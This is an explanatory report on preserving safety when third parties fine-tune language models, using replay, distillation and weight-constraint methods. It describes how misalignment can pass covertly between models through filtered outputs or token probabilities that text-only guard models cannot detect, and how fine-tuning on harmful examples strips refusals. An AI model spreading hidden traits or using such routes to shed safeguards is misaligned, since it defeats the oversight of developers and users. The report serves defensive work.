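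Training on harmless prompts can also make a model less safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an algorithm to find harmless prompts that raised compliance to 83% for Qwen3 14B and 70% for Phi-4 14B when the models were trained on them. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect on their own.

Self-training agents show a similar loss. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own problems and learns by solving them. The model became less safe, but the paper concludes that bad examples in the self-generated data were probably not the cause. The model's safe rate was 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning on this data and 63.5% after reinforcement learning. Filtering the data would therefore help little. More likely, training on the tasks eroded the model's refusals, as other harmless fine-tuning can, and replay from the original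 model could counter that.

If the source has to change, it should probably change rarely. Wang and colleagues compared a teacher that followed the model continuously with one that they updated only every ten steps. The two teachers changed at a similar overall pace, but the model scored 55.00% on competition maths with the teacher updated every ten steps and 34.38% with the continuously updated one. The experiment measured how well the model learned a new skill, so it is only indirect evidence about replay.

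### Hidden traits

Even text that looks harmless can carry a model's traits to another model trained on it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and filter out any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

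Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose that the teacher has since moved a short distance to θ_T, and the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some text. If J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the learning rate, the student's weights change by roughly

η × JᵀJ(θ_T − θ₀)

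The product of this change and the teacher's own movement, θ_T − θ₀, is

η × ‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction and usually moves it some way towards the teacher. That can include the weight changes responsible for the trait. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and the guarantee disappears. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original argument covers only a single step from the shared starting point.

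#### When traits transfer

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They trained versions of Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained model, on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted a transfer when a student's probability of naming that animal was higher than in any of the control students:

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
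|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was possible but usually much weaker. Some of the signal was simply how often the numbers appeared overall. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers with the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

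Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with low-rank training, and traced the trait to a single direction in the student's activations. But Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning. Many third-party fine-tuners use LoRA, so they can't dismiss the risk whether or not the effect depends on it.

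The effect can also depend on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from training but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. Replay normally uses the same chat template as the finished assistant, so the contexts probably match at least in part.

#### Replay from a compromised checkpoint

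If a fine-tuner unknowingly starts from a compromised checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and uses it to write the replay data, replay helps preserve the bad trait the model already has. A fine-tuner with a clean model can also introduce a bad trait by training on answers from a compromised relative, such as a modified copy of the same model. Those answers may come directly from the relative or from a replay set that someone else made with it.

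Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether a clean model can become misaligned by training on a misaligned model's filtered answers. They first trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be misaligned, giving each one bad answers in a single narrow area, such as medical advice. These misaligned copies then answered harmless prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any answers that still looked misaligned. Training clean copies of Llama on the remaining answers raised their average rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 57.6%. When the prompts were maths problems, the rate was 25.6%, even though there were about six times as many examples.

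On-policy distillation did not prevent the transfer. The rate reached 67.2% when the clean model wrote the answers and the misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. Stored probabilities can also carry the trait, even when the teacher didn't write the text. Matching the misaligned teachers' probabilities on reference solutions to maths problems raised the rate to 21.8%. A guard model that reads only the text can't detect a problem in the probabilities.

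#### How the same effect could help

The effect also works in the other direction. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models with an aligned teacher on a broad set of everyday prompts. Both kinds of distillation and supervised training on the teacher's answers brought misalignment back close to the original level, although the prompts were not specifically about safety.

This suggests that the original model's answers to everyday questions may preserve more of its behaviour than their topics indicate. The fine-tuned model starts from the same weights as the model that wrote the answers, which is the best condition for hidden traits to transfer. Replaying these answers would then strengthen both the good and bad traits of the original model.

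A small replay set probably can't rely on this. When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama 3's own uncorrected answers, its harmful score barely improved, even though the prompts were about safety. In contrast, Askin and colleagues trained with only the aligned teacher and no competing task, and they mostly measured bad advice rather than compliance with harmful requests.

The simplest protection against a compromised source is to download the model directly from its developer and generate the answers from that copy. A fine-tuner using someone else's replay set can keep the prompts, discard the answers and any stored probabilities, and generate new answers with the original model. Answers from an unrelated model family would carry hidden traits less strongly, but Tang and colleagues' results show they could still carry some.

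## What third-party fine-tuners can do without the developer's data

A fine-tuner's options depend mainly on their access to the model. Someone with the weights on their own machine can read every token probability and control the chat template. A customer of a hosted service may only be able to send messages and upload a training file.

| What the fine-tuner has | Where replay prompts can come from | Who should answer them | Token probabilities |
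|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights and the alignment data | The developer's dataset | The developer's dataset or the released model | Available |
| Open weights only | The model itself or public datasets | The released model | Available |
| A hosted fine-tuning service | Ordinary requests to the model or public datasets | The hosted model, before tuning | Depends on the service |
| A model that someone else has fine-tuned | The clean original or public datasets | The clean original | Available if the original has open weights |

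### Open weights

If the developer has published its alignment data, replaying that data is the simplest choice. On OLMo 2, it protected safety about as well as GR-SAP's generated data, and fine-tuners don't have to generate or filter it.

The published answers may still differ from the released model's own answers if the developer later applied preference training and reinforcement learning, as in the full OLMo 2 recipe. A fine-tuner could keep the developer's prompts and generate new answers with the final model. This would remove the prompt mismatch and preserve the later training, but the GR-SAP experiments did not include this combination.

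Fine-tuners who have only the open weights can use every method in the earlier sections. Replaying stored text is the easiest to start with. Matching the original model's token probabilities takes more work but is better for keeping the original's behaviour, including its willingness to answer harmless requests.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

A hosted service trains the model on the provider's computers. Users of closed models don't normally control the chat template, as Barbero and colleagues note, so they can't use the empty user turn or GR-SAP's half-written assistant reply.

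Customers can still ask the model for example requests in an ordinary message. They can also take prompts from a public safety dataset and collect the hosted model's answers to them. They should discard the dataset's own answers, because training on those made several models less safe. They should do this before tuning, using the exact version they plan to tune.

Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines, trains open-weight models and returns the most likely tokens at each position with their probabilities. The company's *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* uses these probabilities to run Shenfeld and colleagues' method with the original model as a frozen teacher. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only the top 20 tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary.

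On the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning on tool use cut the science score from 46.35% to 29.19%. With SDFT, the science score was 46.55%, and the model learned tool use almost as well. But when the learning rate was doubled, the SDFT model lost nearly half of its tool-use score when it was then trained on science. None of these tests covered refusals.

The choice of fine-tuning services is also changing. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't create new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down eight days later, along with every fine-tuned version of them. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own service in April 2026, when it let customers train the reasoning model o4-mini from more regions.

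#### Rejected training files

Safety replay needs harmful prompts, but hosted services scan uploaded files for harmful content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. The job fails if the data exceeds a severity threshold, which customers can't change. Microsoft mentions no exemption for harmful prompts paired with refusals. The page describes GPT-4o and GPT-4, so the checks for newer models may differ.

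A user's complaint suggests that a legitimate purpose is not enough to get training data past a fine-tuning service's content check. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer building a classifier needed violent examples, but the service rejected the file for violence. The organisation already had permission to change the content filters for its deployed models, but this did not help with the training check.

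OpenAI's checks are also hard to predict. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's developer forum, a user quotes a rejection for "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies. The user had run the same data through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing.

But OpenAI has accepted at least some refusal data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used its service to repair a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with ten safety examples, the minimum the service allows. Qi and colleagues had earlier included as many as 1,000 safety examples in a GPT-3.5 Turbo run. The wording of the rejection message suggests that the number or share of harmful prompts matters, so a file with 10% replay could fail where one with a smaller share would pass.

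A customer can upload a small trial file before building the whole dataset. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its data check. If the file fails, the customer can try milder prompts, though replay will then cover less of the behaviour that needs protecting.

Providers also test the finished model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks each tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. These checks may catch a serious loss of safety, but none of the categories covers over-refusal, so a model that refused every request could pass.

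### Models that others have already fine-tuned

Many models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of other models. Replay data generated by a damaged or compromised version would help preserve its faults, so the fine-tuner should first find the developer's original release, which the model card often names.

If the later version has a skill worth keeping, such as medical coding, it can answer prompts about that skill while the original answers the safety prompts.

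If nobody can identify the original model, generating replay data from the current one is a poor substitute. A guard model and human reviewers can correct visibly unsafe answers, but they can't identify which of the remaining behaviors came from the first developer. Starting again from a model with a known history will often be easier.

### Licences and terms of service

Some licences and service terms restrict the use of a model's outputs to train other models. Self-generated replay is less likely to violate these terms because the answers are used to train the model that generated them, or a version of it. The risk is greater when a fine-tuner uses a stronger commercial model to generate the answers, as Ding and Wang did with GPT-4.

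OLMo 2 has one of the simpler licensing arrangements. Its weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use and doesn't restrict the model's outputs. Some other open-weight models have custom licences, whose terms can change between versions. Public prompt datasets have their own licences, so a replay set may be subject to more than one.

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes collecting answers from a larger model such as GPT-4.1 and training GPT-4.1 mini on them, so OpenAI supports this use within its own service. The terms of use determine whether a customer may use the same answers to train an open-weight model elsewhere.

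### What replay costs

Fang and colleagues needed only about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU to generate the replay data for each 7B or 8B model, and a fine-tuner can reuse the data for every later task. GR-SAP also replaces some task examples with replay data instead of adding to them, so the number of training examples stays the same. A careful human review of the answers will probably cost more than the computing.

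On-policy distillation takes more compute because the original model has to score new answers throughout training. In Thinking Machines' default settings, the model in training writes four answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, so the original model has to score 256 answers per step. When Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a much smaller model, the on-policy version took about 12 times as long as ThinkSafe.

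Keeping a frozen copy of the original model during training also takes more memory, about 16 GB for an 8B model at the usual two bytes per weight. LoRA avoids most of this because the fine-tuner can switch off the added matrices to recover the original model.

Using the original model as a teacher also requires it to remain available, while stored replay text can be used without it. Thinking Machines has since retired Qwen3-32B from Tinker, so a customer who relied on the service to host it as a teacher would have to run it elsewhere.

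Software for on-policy distillation is now easier to find. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points readers to TRL, an open-source training library, and describes the method as common in frontier training. The developers of GLM-5, for example, finish with a distillation pass from an earlier checkpoint to recover abilities that later training has weakened. For a small team, it still makes sense to try stored replay first and add distillation only if tests show that the model has changed too much.

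### Alternatives to replay

Other methods try to protect safety by limiting how the weights can change, or by repairing them afterwards. Most still need something from the original model:

| Method | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| LoRA | No extra data |
| SafeLoRA | The weights of both the pre-trained and the aligned model |
| WSR-Tune | Harmful prompts with refusals |
| PACT | The original model's confidence in safety-related tokens |
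| One-shot repair | One well-chosen refusal |

LoRA alone is not a reliable safeguard, since Thinking Machines' company assistant lost some of its ability to follow instructions even when it was fine-tuned with LoRA. Microsoft already uses LoRA for its hosted fine-tuning, so its customers can't count it as an additional protection.

SafeLoRA changes the LoRA update after training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues explain that it subtracts the pre-trained model's weights from the aligned model's and uses the difference to identify directions in weight space related to safety. If part of the update matches these directions poorly, SafeLoRA projects that part onto them. This requires no data or further training, but the developer must have published both sets of weights. The difference also includes everything else the model learned after pre-training, such as how to follow instructions, so it is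 only a rough guide to safety.

#### Freezing the important weights

Another idea is to find the weights that matter most for safety and freeze them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They averaged safety scores across direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, where lower is safer. The average was 53.84 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.95 with 10% of the weights frozen, and 18.43 with half frozen.

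Kim and colleagues argue that freezing individual weights works poorly because safety is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, first runs harmful prompts and refusals through the model and records the activations entering each layer. If H is the matrix of these activations and W is the layer's weight matrix, WSR-Tune computes

HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ and W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the directions in which the activations are strongest, and W̃ contains the same weights written in terms of those directions. WSR-Tune then freezes the entries of W̃ that most affect the loss on the refusals and trains the rest. Freezing 10% of the entries this way gave a score of 14.67, better than freezing half of the ordinary weights.

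WSR-Tune still needs safety data that shows which prompts the model should refuse. A third-party fine-tuner could supply this data by generating a replay set, then use it for WSR-Tune, ordinary replay, or both.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes PACT, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's predictions, but only on tokens that play a part in safe answers. This is meant to avoid a problem with penalising KL divergence on every token. When the training data is harmful, a weak penalty doesn't protect refusals, and a strong one stops the model from learning the task. PACT uses the original model's confidence in the safety tokens as a reference, so the fine-tuner needs access to that model or to stored confidence values from it.

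#### One safety example

Zhang and colleagues say a single example can fully restore a fine-tuned model's safety. After the usual fine-tuning, they train the model for ten passes on one exchange, in which the user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines and recommends following security guidelines.

This table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to 330 harmful requests before and after training on database queries:

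| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

The score on database queries fell by no more than 0.2 points, and the results on maths and dialogue summarisation were similar. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took one or two minutes of GPU time.

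Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. One general refusal updates the weights in much the same direction as the average of their whole safety set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete. If most refusals push the weights the same way, one may be enough. This fits the earlier finding that ten safety examples could undo the damage from 100 harmless ones.

The result depends on which refusal is used as the example. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 95.2% of harmful requests. A general refusal reduced this rate to almost zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. They chose their example from 256 refusals written by the original Llama 2 model, using a search that required that model, the fine-tuned model and the task data. Others can reuse the published example without repeating the search.

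"Restores" may also be the wrong word, because all three models ended up giving fewer harmful answers than they did originally. A stronger general tendency to refuse would produce the same numbers, and the paper's list of metrics includes no test of over-refusal. The test requests were also direct, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. One-shot repair takes little enough effort to be worth trying on a model that has already lost some safety, but if a fine-tuner wants to keep the original model's judgement about borderline requests, there is better evidence for matching that model's token probabilities.

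### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Replay helps only people who want to keep the safeguards. Someone who wants a model without them can leave out the replay data or train on harmful answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 95.5%.

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can scan files, test the tuned model or add its own safety examples. Once a developer has released the weights, no one can require any of these steps.

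### A procedure for a clinic

Suppose a clinic wants to adapt an open 8B chat model to answer staff questions about medicine. The closest published test is GR-SAP's run on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions:

| Model | Harmful score, no replay | Harmful score, GR-SAP | Accuracy, no replay | Accuracy, GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 49.49% | 49.04% |
| Llama 3 | 4.78 | 0.70 | 61.06% | 61.32% |
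| Qwen2.5 | 15.91 | 10.89 | 62.27% | 62.45% |
| Mistral | 41.01 | 13.05 | 56.93% | 52.71% |

Three of the models kept their medical accuracy. Mistral lost about four points, though its result varied a lot between runs. Exam questions with single-letter answers are a long way from real clinical conversations, so the clinic would need its own tests. It could proceed as follows:

1. Save the original. Download the model directly from its developer and keep an untouched copy of the weights, chat template and licence. Run the tests in step 5 on this copy first, so that there is something to compare the tuned model with.

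2. Generate the replay data. Use GR-SAP's method to produce harmful requests, and add medical topics such as overdoses and prescription fraud. Collect harmless questions that sound alarming too, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. Have the original model answer all of them. It has never seen the clinic's records, so its answers can't reveal anything from them.

3. Check the answers. Run a guard model, then have a clinician read the answers it flags and a sample of the rest. Replace an answer with a refusal only if the request itself is harmful. If the question was reasonable and the answer was bad, write a better answer. Remove any refusal that contradicts the new task, such as one that declines to give a toxic dose to a doctor.

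4. Mix at 10% and train. With 8,300 medical examples, this means adding about 922 replay examples. Making a third to a half of them harmless should help limit over-refusal. More replay is not necessarily safer, and if the medical answers are very short, the clinic should also check what share of the tokens comes from replay. For full fine-tuning, Fang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.000002, which is a cautious place to start. Save a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and train a second copy without replay for comparison.

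5. Test the original and both tuned models with the same system prompt and settings. Measure the harmful score on plain requests and jailbreaks, using a different guard model from the one in step 3. Measure over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and on alarming but legitimate medical questions that were not in the training data. Measure task accuracy on questions that the clinic set aside before training.

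Staff should also read some of the answers themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a test of harmfulness and a test of compliance could lead to different conclusions about the same models. Small differences may also be due to chance. If the original model refuses 12 of the 250 safe prompts and the tuned model refuses 17, the rate rises from 4.8% to 6.8% on a difference of only five prompts. The clinic will learn more from looking at which prompts changed than from the percentages.

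If the harmful score has risen, the clinic can try an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate, then on-policy distillation from the saved original. If over-refusal has risen, it can add more harmless questions that resemble the refused ones. If accuracy is too low, it can compare the model with the copy trained without replay to see whether replay is the cause.
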